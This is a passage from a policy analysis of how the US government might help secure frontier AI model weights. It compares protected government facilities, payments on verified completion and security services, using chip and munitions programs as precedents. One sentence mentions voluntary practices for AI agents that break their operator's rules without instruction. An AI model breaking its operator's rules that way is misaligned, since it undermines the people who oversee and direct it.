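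Agencies would also need authority to use public computers for a private company's product. The Department of Energy's scientific user facilities are a partial precedent, since companies can do proprietary research there if they pay the full cost. A similar arrangement would give a developer access to government protection while still paying for computing. It would also fit the White House's August 2026 strategy for national security research, described in MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D*. Under that strategy, federal research money should "complement rather than compete with private sector investment" and do more where companies have little reason to invest. This principle better supports paying for SL5 protection than buying ordinary AI chips, which companies already buy in large numbers.

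Storing a frontier model's weights at a government site would be much simpler than running the model there. The weights fit on a small number of storage drives, so the government could hold them in an existing vault without a large power supply or new chips. The developer could encrypt the file and keep the key at another site, so a thief would need both. This would suit a model that the developer had retired or decided not to release, provided the developer deleted its other copies. It would not work for a model in daily use, because the developer would still need the weights on its own machines.

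## Earlier cases in chips and munitions

No published study appears to compare protected facilities with cash grants as ways of securing AI models. The closest evidence comes from older US programs for making chips and weapons, where officials also had to decide how much of a secure plant the government should own.

| Program | Who owns the plant | Who runs it | What the government pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
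| Trusted Foundry | IBM, later GlobalFoundries | The owner | Vetted production and a guaranteed place for small orders |
| Secure Enclave | Intel | Intel | Protected production of advanced chips |
| Army ammunition plants and nuclear weapons laboratories | Government | A contractor | Running costs, the contractor's fee and most new construction |

In all these programs the government was mainly protecting its own designs and supplies. A frontier developer in a government facility would be entrusting its own property to the state, so it would have more reason to worry about the terms.

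### The Trusted Foundry program

A foundry is a plant that makes chips to its customers' designs. By the early 2000s much of this work had moved to Asia, and US officials feared that a foreign plant could copy a secret design or add a malicious circuit. In 2003 Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to obtain trusted chips for weapons and intelligence systems, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The Defense Department and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry program in 2004.

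The government contracted with IBM rather than build a plant. In *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak (2015) told a House subcommittee that IBM got the contract without competition because it was the only US-based company that could make sufficiently advanced chips. Mak oversaw reviews of defense purchasing at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

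An NSA office managed the contract for the whole government. To count as trusted, a supplier had to pass an assessment of its staff and processes, and later rules required security clearances for the plant and the workers. IBM made small batches of specialized chips at its plants in East Fishkill, New York, and Burlington, Vermont. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes one of the contracts as paying for a "trusted enclave" inside a commercial plant. The government was also paying for a place in the production schedule, since its small orders, as the National Academies point out, could not compete with commercial customers' bulk orders.

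The total cost is hard to establish. *DOD, NSA Enter A New World Order*, published by the advocacy group Coalition for Prosperous America, values the original ten-year IBM contract at more than $600 million. Military & Aerospace Electronics gives $576 million for a ten-year contract, which may be a later one. Department of Defense budget papers list $49 million for the program in fiscal 2016 and $53 million for 2017, and a later edition lists $129 million for 2018 and $121 million for 2019. The budget figures come from a single line and may leave out what individual weapons programs paid for their chips.

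Access was still much cheaper than owning a plant. Mak estimated that an advanced chip plant would cost several billion dollars to build and could cost several billion more each year to run. The 2018 budget line is about 4 percent of a $3 billion annual running cost.

The arrangement left the military dependent on one company, IBM. By August 2014 the Defense Department had accredited 63 other suppliers, 15 of which could manufacture chips, but none matched IBM's most advanced technology. Industry officials told GAO that customers made little use of the accredited suppliers. Mak testified that the department's strategy covered tampering and leaks but not the risk of losing its only advanced supplier. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had warned in 2005 that the department dealt with supply problems only as they arose.

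In October 2014 IBM announced that it would pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip manufacturing business. GlobalFoundries had its headquarters in the United States but belonged to an Abu Dhabi state fund. According to a 2015 U.S. House hearing, the government committee that reviews foreign investments approved the deal. The transfer took place in July 2015. GAO found no alternative that the military could use in the near term, so the Defense Department kept buying from the same plants under their new owner.

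The government could have blocked the transfer, but it would then have depended on IBM, which was willing to pay to leave the business. A contract for access could not make chip manufacturing profitable for IBM, and the military's orders were too small to change IBM's decision.

The technology also fell behind. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing in nanometers, and a smaller number means a newer generation. According to *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017), the government was still working in July 2017 with a single plant that could make nothing newer than 32-nanometer chips. Intel had been selling 32-nanometer chips since 2010, so the trusted plant was about seven years behind. Secure production later reached 14 nanometers but stopped there when GlobalFoundries put its 7-nanometer process on hold, Semiconductor Engineering reported. That was in 2018, the year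 Apple began selling phones with 7-nanometer chips.

The partnership has nevertheless lasted. In September 2023 GlobalFoundries (2023) announced a new ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion, with an initial award of $17.3 million. Defense and Munitions describes it as the third consecutive ten-year contract. The ceiling does not commit the Pentagon to spending that much.

The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) concludes that the program limited which companies the department could work with, and argues that the military must now learn to use ordinary commercial plants. The difficulty was partly bad luck, because defense advisers in 2006 expected American chip manufacturing to meet military needs for another 10 to 20 years and did not foresee how heavily foreign governments would subsidize new plants.

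These sources are good evidence about cost, supply and technology. None of them reports whether spies stole designs from the trusted plants or tampered with the chips made there, so they cannot show how well the vetting worked.

A similar delay would do more harm in AI. Weapons stay in service for decades, so their designers often want old chips, while a frontier developer needs new ones to keep up with its rivals. If the useful output of an AI chip doubles every *d* years, a facility that is *L* years behind needs 2^(*L*/*d*) times as many chips to do the same work. If *d* is two years (an illustrative figure), a seven-year lag means about 11 times as many chips, and a three-year lag nearly three times as many.

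A data center is easier to update than a chip plant. To make a new generation of chips, a foundry must develop a new process and install new machinery, which costs billions of dollars. A data center operator can buy the latest chips and install them in the existing building if the power, cooling and shielding are adequate. If a protected data center fell behind, the cause would more likely be slow budgets or security approvals.

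IBM's exit is a more direct warning, because a government that relies on a private company's protected data center could lose it the same way unless the contract restricts a sale.

### Intel's Secure Enclave award

In September 2024 the Biden administration awarded Intel up to $3 billion for a program called Secure Enclave. Intel (2024) said the program was designed to expand the trusted production of advanced chips for the US government. The money came from the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion for building and expanding chip plants in the United States.

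The Commerce Department manages that fund, but the Defense Department oversees Secure Enclave, and the two had disagreed about who should pay. Citing Bloomberg, Shilov writes in *Intel cleared to get $3.5 billion to make advanced chips for Pentagon* that the Pentagon had planned to contribute $2.5 billion but withdrew, leaving Commerce to cover the whole amount. The award also bypassed the usual application process, according to Fortune (2024). Some officials in Washington questioned whether the government should rely so heavily on one company.

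Despite its name, the Secure Enclave program may not produce a separate building. Tom's Hardware's *Intel confirms $3 billion award for Secure Enclave* estimates that military chips bring in only 1 to 2 percent of a foundry's revenue. It infers that Intel chose another way to meet the security rules because a dedicated production area would cost too much. According to Manufacturing Dive, the money also helps Intel prepare 18A, its most advanced manufacturing process, for commercial customers. The award is therefore partly a security subsidy and partly general support for Intel's chip business.

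Neither Intel nor the government appears to have published the full conditions of the Secure Enclave award. In August 2025, the Trump administration changed the award by converting Intel's unpaid CHIPS Act money into a purchase of Intel shares. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, shows that the government treated the Secure Enclave money differently from a larger award for Intel's ordinary plants. The U.S. Department of Commerce had originally tied that larger award to construction milestones.

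| | Award for commercial plants | Secure Enclave award |
|---|---|---|
| Original amount | Up to $7.865 billion | Up to $3 billion |
| Still to be paid in August 2025 | $5.695 billion | $3.1748 billion |
| Conditions after the change | Milestones lifted, payment as soon as practicable | Secure Enclave's own conditions still apply |
| Shares for the government | About 275 million | About 159 million, released as Intel receives the money |

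Intel gave no reason in its notice for the increase in the Secure Enclave amount. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) confirms that the agreement released Intel from its milestones for the commercial plants. The government thus gave up most of its conditions on building the commercial plants but kept its conditions on Secure Enclave production.

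Intel placed the Secure Enclave shares in escrow, a holding account, and releases one to the government for every $20 it receives. If any shares are left when Intel can no longer earn money under the program, the government gets half of them for free and Intel cancels the rest. This rule applies whatever the reason for the missing payments, even if Congress failed to provide the money. A developer offered the same terms would want an exception for payments that the government withheld.

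The agreement also makes it more expensive for Intel to give up its foundry business, as IBM did. If Intel's stake in that business falls below 51 percent within five years, the government may buy up to about 241 million more Intel shares at $20 each. The Congressional Research Service reports that Intel's chief financial officer described the conversion as a way to deter the company from selling its foundry.

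Intel has yet to receive most of the Secure Enclave money. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report, shows that 143 million of the 159 million shares were still in escrow on 27 June 2026. At $20 a share, Intel had received about $315 million, a tenth of the total, nearly two years after the award. It released 7 million shares in the latest quarter, or about $140 million. At that pace, the remaining $2.86 billion would take another five years, although payments could speed up as production grows.

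These payments mean Intel has met some of the conditions, but there is no public count of finished chips. An earlier Pentagon program, RAMP-C, let defense companies design and test prototypes using 18A. Intel announced in July 2026 that RAMP-C had ended, and ExecutiveBiz's *Intel Foundry Wraps Up RAMP-C, Turns to Secure Enclave for Defense Chips* says the program's customers can now move to Secure Enclave for volume production.

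In November 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that about 70 percent of the chips made with its 18A process now came out usable and that the company had signed its first outside customer for the process, according to ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026). He did not name the customer, and Intel did not confirm the deal in a press release or regulatory filing.

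The protected production depends on the rest of Intel's business, so the company's finances affect security. Intel's foundry division lost $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 15 times what Secure Enclave paid the company in those three months. Outside customers provided only $293 million of the division's $5.8 billion in revenue, and nearly all the rest came from other parts of Intel. The award helps, but it is far too small to keep a struggling manufacturer in business.

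Intel also gave up more than it expected. Its share price rose steeply after the agreement, while the government's price stayed at $20. By the end of June 2026, Intel had recorded a liability of $15.6 billion for the shares still in escrow, more than five times the cash it had yet to receive for them. No cash left the company, but its other shareholders now own a smaller part of it. On those figures, the Secure Enclave money was no longer a subsidy to those shareholders. A frontier developer whose value was rising quickly would run the same risk if it exchanged shares for security funding at a fixed price.

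Secure Enclave is the closest of these programs to a cash grant with security conditions. It has shown that the government can make payments depend on protected production and keep that condition after a change of administration, but it has not yet shown that the money produces a secure supply of chips. The slow pace of payment would also suit AI poorly, because a developer that replaces its chips about every four years could install and retire a whole generation before receiving all the money.

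### Plants that the government owns

The government can also own a plant and hire a company to run it, an arrangement called government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO). The Army makes much of its ammunition this way, for example at Lake City in Missouri and Radford in Virginia. The three nuclear weapons laboratories are run the same way. The arrangement resembles government-hosted computing, except that the plants produce mainly for the government.

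At these plants, the contractor does the daily maintenance, but the government pays for it through the contract and normally finances major rebuilding. The government can therefore save money in the short term by postponing repairs. To spread the cost, Congress has authorized the Army to let contractors rent out idle parts of an ammunition plant or use them for commercial work, and the income helps maintain the site. Lake City's operator, for instance, also makes ammunition for civilian buyers. This is a useful precedent for an AI developer that wants to run a commercial model in a government building.

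The government often bears the loss if a contractor's work goes badly wrong. The Price-Anderson Act requires the Department of Energy to cover its contractors' liability for nuclear accidents, and another law lets the Army promise similar cover for unusually hazardous work. Private insurers would be reluctant to take on such risks. Congress wrote both laws with explosions and radiation in mind, so an AI developer could not assume that either would compensate it for stolen model weights. It would need a specific promise in its contract.

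The Army ammunition plants at Lake City and Radford opened in 1941, and the Army now has a 15-year plan to modernize its ammunition plants, depots and arsenals. At Y-12, a Department of Energy plant in Oak Ridge, workers still process enriched uranium in a building from the 1940s. The government kept these plants because it might need them in a war, even when peacetime orders were too small to justify new equipment.

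The Pentagon's own chip plant, at the Defense Microelectronics Activity, shows the same tendency, although government staff run it instead of a contractor. The agency buys licenses to make chips that commercial manufacturers have discontinued or will not produce in small numbers. The Department of Defense calls it the military's "supplier of last resort." This is valuable for aging aircraft, but it does not show that the government could keep up with the newest chips. In 2015, Mak included a government-owned chip plant in her list of long-term alternatives to IBM, but she said that all the options carried risks.

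The weapons laboratories have done better with computers. Lawrence Livermore began using its Sierra supercomputer in 2018 and installed the successor, El Capitan, about six years later. The laboratory buys finished machines from commercial suppliers, so it can replace the computers while keeping the same guarded site. This arrangement is much more like an AI data center than an ammunition plant is, but six years is longer than a frontier developer usually waits for new computers.

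Government-owned sites can still be poorly guarded. In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on its outside wall and struck it with hammers, but did not get inside or take any uranium.

The Department of Energy's inspector general found that the fences had set off alarms, but guards responded poorly because false alarms were so common. A camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for months, and repairs to security equipment had fallen behind. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance workers. One contractor ran the plant and another supplied the guards. Federal officials at the site knew about some of these problems but believed they were supposed to let the contractors handle them.

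The failure at Y-12 happened even though the site had armed guards, several fences and some of the most sensitive material in the country. A government data center could have the same weakness if the developer, the building's operator and the guard company each expected someone else to fix a broken sensor. To avoid this, the contract would have to name who repairs the equipment and who may stop work until it is fixed.

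A less dramatic failure at Los Alamos is more relevant to model weights. In 2006 police found classified weapons documents at the home of a contract worker with a security clearance who had carried some of the files out on a USB drive. The laboratory's guards and background checks had not prevented a worker with legitimate access from copying data. A modern model's weights would have filled many thousands of the USB drives sold at the time, but today a single pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte.

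## Protected facilities compared with cash grants

Economists usually start by assuming that giving people cash is better than giving them goods or services, because they can buy what the giver intended or something they need more. Governments still provide food, housing and medical care, and Janet Currie and Firouz Gahvari reviewed the explanations for this in *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind* (2008). They concluded that two reasons account for most such programs. Officials may believe they know what is good for recipients better than the recipients do, or taxpayers may care more about a particular thing recipients consume, such as food for their children, than about recipients' general happiness.

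The taxpayers' reason applies to AI security because the public gains a lot if fewer models end up in a hostile state's hands, and little from making a frontier developer richer.

In-kind help sometimes has the same effect as cash. Suppose a developer plans to spend $500 million on security and the government supplies $300 million worth of the same protection. The developer can cut its own security budget by $300 million and buy chips, as it could with a cash grant. In-kind help has a different effect only when it provides more protection than the developer would have bought, or protection it could not buy. An SL3 facility would therefore act mostly like a cash grant, since developers already have commercial reasons to reach that level. An SL5 facility would probably add protection that developers would otherwise lack.

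Whether the government or a private company should own such a facility is a separate question. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny analyzed it for public services in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997). In their model, a contract cannot specify every aspect of quality, and whoever runs the service can look for ways to cut costs or improve it. A private owner keeps the savings from a cost cut even if it harms quality in ways the contract does not cover. Let *e* be the effort spent on cutting costs, measured in dollars, *c*(*e*) the money saved and *b*(*e*) the damage to quality. The private owner keeps cutting until *c*′(*e*) = 1, when another dollar of effort saves only one dollar. The socially best level of effort is lower, where *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1, because it takes the damage to quality into account. A public manager needs approval for any change and keeps only part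 of the gain, and so has less reason to make harmful cuts or to improve the service.

The three economists applied the model to prisons, where an operator can save money by hiring fewer or less experienced guards. A data center operator could likewise postpone repairs to alarms or shorten background checks, and outsiders might not notice for months. But the building's chips, cooling and training software improve quickly, and the model implies that private ownership is better where innovation matters. This suggests that the government should handle guarding and inspection at an AI data center, and the developer should handle the computing.

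### The case for a protected facility

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the federal government must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. Supporters of public facilities could build on that view, but they would need more specific reasons to favor facilities, because the government could also meet that responsibility with money, services or regulation.

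A developer's wealth is a reason not to give it an unconditional grant, but it is hardly a reason against a grant that depends on security work. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls Anthropic's recent stock market listing "massive," and OpenAI was able to sign up for 8 gigawatts of data centers for 20 years. If such a company neglects security, another few hundred million dollars will not change its mind. But rich companies turn down unprofitable spending just as poor ones do, and a payment that depends on the security work would make that work profitable. Money may also be tighter than it looks. Datta (2025), in *Compute in America*, a talk on IFP's proposals, said that companies would love to invest more in secure data centers but that these require a lot of capital. Where the main drawback of security is lost research time, money is a poor remedy, and a facility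 would be a better one only if it slowed researchers less than hardening the developer's own site would.

Developers cannot buy some kinds of protection, including security clearances, classified warnings and a military response. The government could provide most of these at a private site, so they are a stronger argument for government help than for a government building. But a shared location does make some of the help cheaper or easier to provide. Stationing an armed response force at one campus costs much less than at ten, and cleared staff can discuss a classified warning on the spot if the building already has an accredited room. Federal guards also have clearer legal authority over government buildings than over a tenant's servers.

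The risk that a developer will divert a subsidy is a strong reason to avoid unconditional grants but only a weak reason to prefer a building. A building is harder to divert than cash because a developer cannot spend it on chips or salaries, but the developer can still spend what it saves on premises. It could also fill the protected space with routine work while researchers kept copies of the weights elsewhere. A contract could reserve the building for protected models and require the developer to delete other copies, but a grant contract could also withhold the money until an inspector had approved the finished work.

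Facilities have a clearer advantage in verification. A government that runs the entrances has its own record of who came in, what they carried and how quickly guards answered each alarm. At a private site, an inspector sees what the developer is doing on the day of the visit, and the developer may relax the rules afterwards. But officials who run a site have reasons to overlook their own failures, and at Y-12 they left known problems to the contractors that ran and guarded the plant. The government could reduce this problem by having a different agency test the site. In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked specifications for top-tier mock attacks second among all AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness, although some of the survey's researchers work for a company that sells such tests. The same attacks could test a site paid for by a grant, so the facility's advantage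 is greatest for guards, doors and deliveries, which officials can watch continuously, and smaller for software.

The last argument is that one facility can serve several developers. If a guard force costs $50 million a year (an invented figure), five developers at one site would cost the public $10 million each. But rivals may not want to share a building, and a thief who got past the common defenses could reach every developer's models. If each of five separate sites had a 5 percent chance of a theft, an average of 0.25 developers would lose a model. One shared site with the same 5 percent chance would have the same average if a break-in exposed everyone, but all five developers would lose their models together. The chance of a theft would probably also rise, because five models in one place would justify a larger attack. The government could give each developer its own building, network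 and encryption keys behind a common fence. That would contain much of the danger, but it would limit the savings to shared items such as guards and roads.

### The case for a grant

A grant's most obvious advantage is speed. To open a new facility, an agency must obtain money from Congress, choose a site, review the environmental effects and hire a builder. A developer with a grant can order cameras and encryptors immediately and add shielding to a data center it is already designing. A grant cannot shorten the wait for products that do not yet exist, such as accelerators that meet the draft SL5 standard. The grant may also arrive slowly, as Intel found with its Secure Enclave award. Grants are therefore faster mainly for protection that companies can already buy, provided that the government can write the conditions quickly.

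A developer with a grant can also fit the security work to its own systems. Its engineers know how their chips connect, which programs need the weights and where a security check would delay training. Officials designing a standard building might provide too little cooling for the next generation of chips or choose rules that clash with the developer's software. However, the developer may choose the measures that slow its research least rather than those that protect the weights best. An agency can limit this by paying for a result, such as surviving a mock attack, and leaving the method to the developer. This only partly works for SL5, because government testers with a few months cannot imitate a state operation that lasts several years.

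A developer can also spend a grant everywhere it keeps the weights, including the least protected site, and on protecting secrets outside data centers. Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*, reported that authorities had arrested an OpenAI software engineer in October 2026 on allegations that he hid a sophisticated recording device in a company office. According to the court complaint, OpenAI frequently used the office for meetings about government work, product plans and other highly confidential matters. If the allegations are true, a protected data center would not have prevented the recording, but a grant could have paid for searches of the office. However, a developer may spread the money too thinly. For example, $400 million divided among 20 sites is only $20 million each. An agency could require the developer to delete unnecessary copies of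 the weights before spending anything on walls, since deletion costs very little.

A grant also avoids leaving the public with an empty building if the developer moves out, fails, merges with a rival or publishes the weights that the building was meant to protect. The public would still have spent the grant, but a contract could require the developer to repay part of it if it left early. The armed forces or intelligence agencies might use an empty government building, because they want secure computing of their own. The building is less likely to stay empty if it has enough power and fiber-optic cable nearby for other users, and more likely to if it suits only one developer's equipment.

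### An example in millions of dollars

In an example with invented figures, hardening a developer's site to SL5 costs $600 million, including the value of any research time the work takes up. The better protection is worth $200 million to the developer and $1 billion to the public. The total benefit of $1.2 billion exceeds the cost, but the developer will not pay $600 million for something worth $200 million to it.

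An unconditional grant of 400 does not change this. If the developer spends the grant and its own money on hardening, it ends with 400 + 200 − 600 = 0. If it does no hardening, it ends with 400, so it keeps the grant and the public pays 400 for no extra security.

A payment of 400 on verified completion lets the developer just break even on the work. It gets nothing if it does nothing, so any slightly larger payment gives it a reason to go ahead. At 400, the public gains 1,000 − 400 = 600.

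That assumes money can buy equivalent security. If private substitutes for clearances, classified intelligence and armed response are weak, the same work might give the public only half the benefit, or 500, for a net gain of 100.

Suppose the government instead plans a facility for 600, but overruns of 20 percent raise the cost to 720. The government charges no rent, and the facility gives the full public benefit of 1,000, for a net gain of 280. The developer still values the better protection at 200, so it will move in only if it values the lost research speed at no more than 200.

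| Instrument | Public cost | Public benefit | Public's net gain | Developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional grant | 400 | 0 | −400 | 400 |
| Payment on completion, if money buys the full benefit | 400 | 1,000 | 600 | 0 |
| Payment on completion, if money buys half the benefit | 400 | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| Rent-free facility | 720 | 1,000 | 280 | 200 minus the cost of lost research speed |

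If *m* is the share of the public benefit that money can buy, the payment on completion gives the public 1,000*m* − 400. This equals the facility's 280 when *m* is 0.68, so the payment is better for the public than the facility only if money can buy more than 68 percent of the benefit.

The facility needs such a large advantage in protection because it costs the public 320 more than a cash grant. The developer pays 200 of the cost itself under a grant but not with a rent-free facility, and the facility's overruns add the other 120.

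The $200 million limit on lost research speed is fairly strict. The Carnegie Endowment's estimate of the cost of delays, scaled up to a 1-gigawatt data center, is about $5 billion a year, so $200 million would cover only about two weeks. If moving in cost the developer $300 million, the government could pay the $100 million above the limit and still gain $180 million. If it cost $380 million, the government would pay $180 million and the public's gain would fall to $100 million, the same as from a payment that bought half the benefit.

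### How much depends on the assumptions

The example reduces uncertain losses over many years to single sums. It also assumes that the government knows what hardening costs and what it is worth to the developer. But a developer could exaggerate its costs to seek a larger payment. If it persuaded officials that hardening cost 700, it would collect 500 and keep 100 as profit.

Under other assumptions, the two instruments break even at a different share, shown in the right-hand column of the table below. The payment on completion is better if money can buy more than that share, and the facility is better if money can buy less.

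| Change to the example | Share of the benefit at which the two tie |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| The facility has no cost overruns | 80% |
| The facility costs 900 instead of 720 | 50% |
| Weaker protection also reduces the developer's own benefit in proportion | 73% |
| Each dollar of public spending costs the economy $1.25 because of the effects of taxation | 60% |
| The facility provides only 80% of the public benefit because copies remain elsewhere | 48% |
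| The developer's gain counts too, and moving in costs it no research speed | 88% |

Leaving copies elsewhere reduces the facility's net gain more than any other change considered. The facility costs the same however many other copies exist, so losing a fifth of the public benefit cuts the net gain from 280 to 80. Even the weak payment, which buys only half the benefit, would then be slightly better.

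The table also leaves out the savings from sharing a facility. Suppose a second developer could move in for another 400. The facility would cost 1,120 for two developers, or 560 each, and the tie would rise to 84 percent. That saving would disappear if the developers refused to share, or if the government built space for two and only one came.

### Services at the developer's own site

The government can supply some of the missing protection without building anything. In section 4(c) of NSPM-11, Trump gave defense, energy and intelligence officials until 3 October 2026 to develop security partnerships with "willing" AI companies. According to the text published by the White House, these may include threat intelligence, joint mock attacks on AI systems, help with vetting staff, and research that companies cannot do alone. Agencies may also improve the physical and cyber security of data centers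 and offer technical support similar to what defense contractors receive. The NSA already gives those contractors free services, such as blocking connections to known malicious web addresses. The partnerships are also meant to counter distillation, which protected buildings cannot prevent.

In the example, suppose services cost the government 60 and raise the share of the benefit that money can buy from 50 to 80 percent. If the government also paid 400 on completion, the public would gain 800 − 460 = 340, compared with 280 from a facility. The services and payment together would be better than the facility as long as the share rose above 74 percent.

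Services alone would achieve less. A developer may learn from a classified warning that spies are targeting its engineers, but it still has to pay for new controls and accept slower work. Section 4(c) doesn't oblige companies to act on the advice or agencies to offer every service on the list, and the whole memorandum depends on available funding. Even so, experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked the sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

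No agency appears to have publicly announced a partnership under section 4(c) by the deadline. This is only weak evidence that none was formed, because agencies and companies have reasons to keep such arrangements secret. The administration was also slow to publish related policies. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted on 13 October that the administration had not yet released its framework for AI models.

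The nearest public result came on 16 October, when NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of "super intelligence," the administration's new term for AI. The NSA (2026) contributed through its Super Intelligence Security Center, which is probably the new name of the AI Security Center that Trump assigned to the partnerships. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the practices address AI agents that break their operator's rules without instructions from anyone. An attack by a foreign spy is therefore not the kind of incident they cover. Some of the practices would still make theft harder, including giving each program as little access as possible, sending network traffic through a monitored gateway and restricting ways to copy weights. But developers would have to carry them out themselves, whereas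 section 4(c) promises direct help.

Before the deadline, the NSA was also talking to developers about a separate voluntary program that gives officials up to 30 days' early access to certain models for testing. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" (ExecutiveGov, *Tim Kosiba*, 2026). He did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). Testing might lead to closer cooperation on security, but it does not itself protect a developer's weights.

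Congress or the president could also designate AI as critical infrastructure, like the power grid or the water supply. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes one such proposal, which would make CISA the lead agency for protecting models and data centers. The designation would give AI companies access to a range of federal services and tools, but it would not by itself pay for their hardening or require them to reach a particular security level.

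### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

How much security the public should pay for also depends on what developers would do without a subsidy. The public evidence from 2026 is mixed and reveals little about spending to secure model weights. Neither Anthropic's revised safety policy nor the draft SL5 standard's mention of security staff from both companies shows what either company plans to build.

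Prosecutors and OpenAI disclosed the alleged spying case involving the company. At least one suspected insider was caught, but an arrest doesn't show how many others escaped notice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called the case a "serious situation," according to Frudd, and warned that both companies and the government need to be wary of espionage.

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic joined Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft in supporting a move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Frontier developers had discovered new weaknesses in cryptography, and the NSA told agencies responsible for national security systems to strengthen their defenses. CBS News quotes a comment that the developers had "disclosed responsibly" and that the government had moved fast. The episode shows that developers and the NSA can work together quickly without sharing a building,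 at least when the developers have useful information to give, but it is not evidence that the NSA can protect the developers equally well.

None of these steps shows whether either company would reach SL4 or SL5 with its own money. Before offering a subsidy, the government would need an audit of the protections the developer already had or had firmly planned. It could then pay only for protection beyond those. Otherwise a developer might postpone planned improvements in the hope that taxpayers would cover them.

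### Training

For training up to SL4, a payment on verified completion is likely the best instrument. Gekker and colleagues expect private money to be enough to reach that level within two to three years, so cash should buy most of the benefit. It also lets the developer keep using several sites and replace its chips when it wants. If the developer's main obstacle is weak vetting or a lack of access to intelligence, the government can add services under section 4(c) for much less than a new building would cost.

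A protected facility is the better choice for training only if several conditions all hold. The model must be important enough to attract an SL5-class attack, and private substitutes, even with government services, must leave a large gap in protection. The site must have enough computing capacity and power for the whole training run. The developer must move or protect every other copy of the model, and must either lose little research time or be compensated for the loss. The facility must also open in time, which rules out a five-year construction project for a model whose training starts next year.

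An unconditional grant suits only a developer that already wants to harden its systems but cannot raise the money. For example, if hardening cost 600 and were worth 700 to a small developer, a grant might let the developer go ahead. A government loan would do the same at lower cost to the government if the developer could later repay it. The largest developers are much less likely to have trouble raising the money.

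### Storage

For storing a retired or unreleased model that nobody is using, a protected facility is better than a cash grant, provided that the developer deletes its other copies and rarely needs the model back. Keeping such a model in a government vault would slow the developer's research very little, and the risk of slower research is what made the case for a training facility uncertain. Using a suitable vault that the government already has would also avoid most of the construction cost and the risk of an empty building.

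Encrypting the stored weights would add protection, but the NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data hoping to decrypt it later, and they could do the same with stolen weights. This risk matters less for an ordinary retired model, which newer models will probably overtake, than for one that could still help someone make a biological weapon decades from now. Such a model needs a guarded vault as well as strong encryption. The developer should deliver the key by hand, because quantum computers mainly threaten the methods used to exchange keys over a network.

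A vault does little to protect a model in daily use. A payment on completion is better for such a model because it can fund protection for every place the weights are stored, including backups. If a developer already protects those places well, services may be enough. Testers could look for forgotten copies in a mock attack, and the government could vet the few administrators who can read the files.

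## What a developer and the public give up

The price of a protected facility does not account for the consequences of a dispute between a developer and its host, the researchers who could not work there, the effect on competing firms, the danger of keeping several models in one place, or the public's difficulty in learning what happens inside.

### Dependence on the state

A government that owns a building can lock its tenant out. If it also owns the computers, it can keep running the tenant's model for purposes the tenant rejects. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 gives some idea of how a host might use these powers.

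The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to another of its platforms and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

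Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. OpenAI announced its own deal for the Pentagon's classified network the same day, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump directs U.S. agencies to toss Anthropic’s AI*. The following Monday the NNSA, which also runs the Savannah River land competition, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. By September the Pentagon was about to move its last classified work off Claude, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

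Anthropic lost government customers, but it trained its models in private data centers and could continue its research. A developer that trained in a government building could also lose its training site. Losing a 1-gigawatt site for six months would cost about $2.5 billion, based on the earlier figure of $5 billion per year of delay. An 8 percent chance of that loss would cancel the $200 million that better protection was worth to the developer in the earlier invented example.

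Hosting also changes who controls the model. According to iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, feared that a model could "just stop in the middle of an operation" if a user broke the vendor's terms. But the California court found it undisputed that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask. The company's limits on use are only contractual promises. A hosted model may still refuse some requests, because it learned to do so in training and the government's copy has the same weights.

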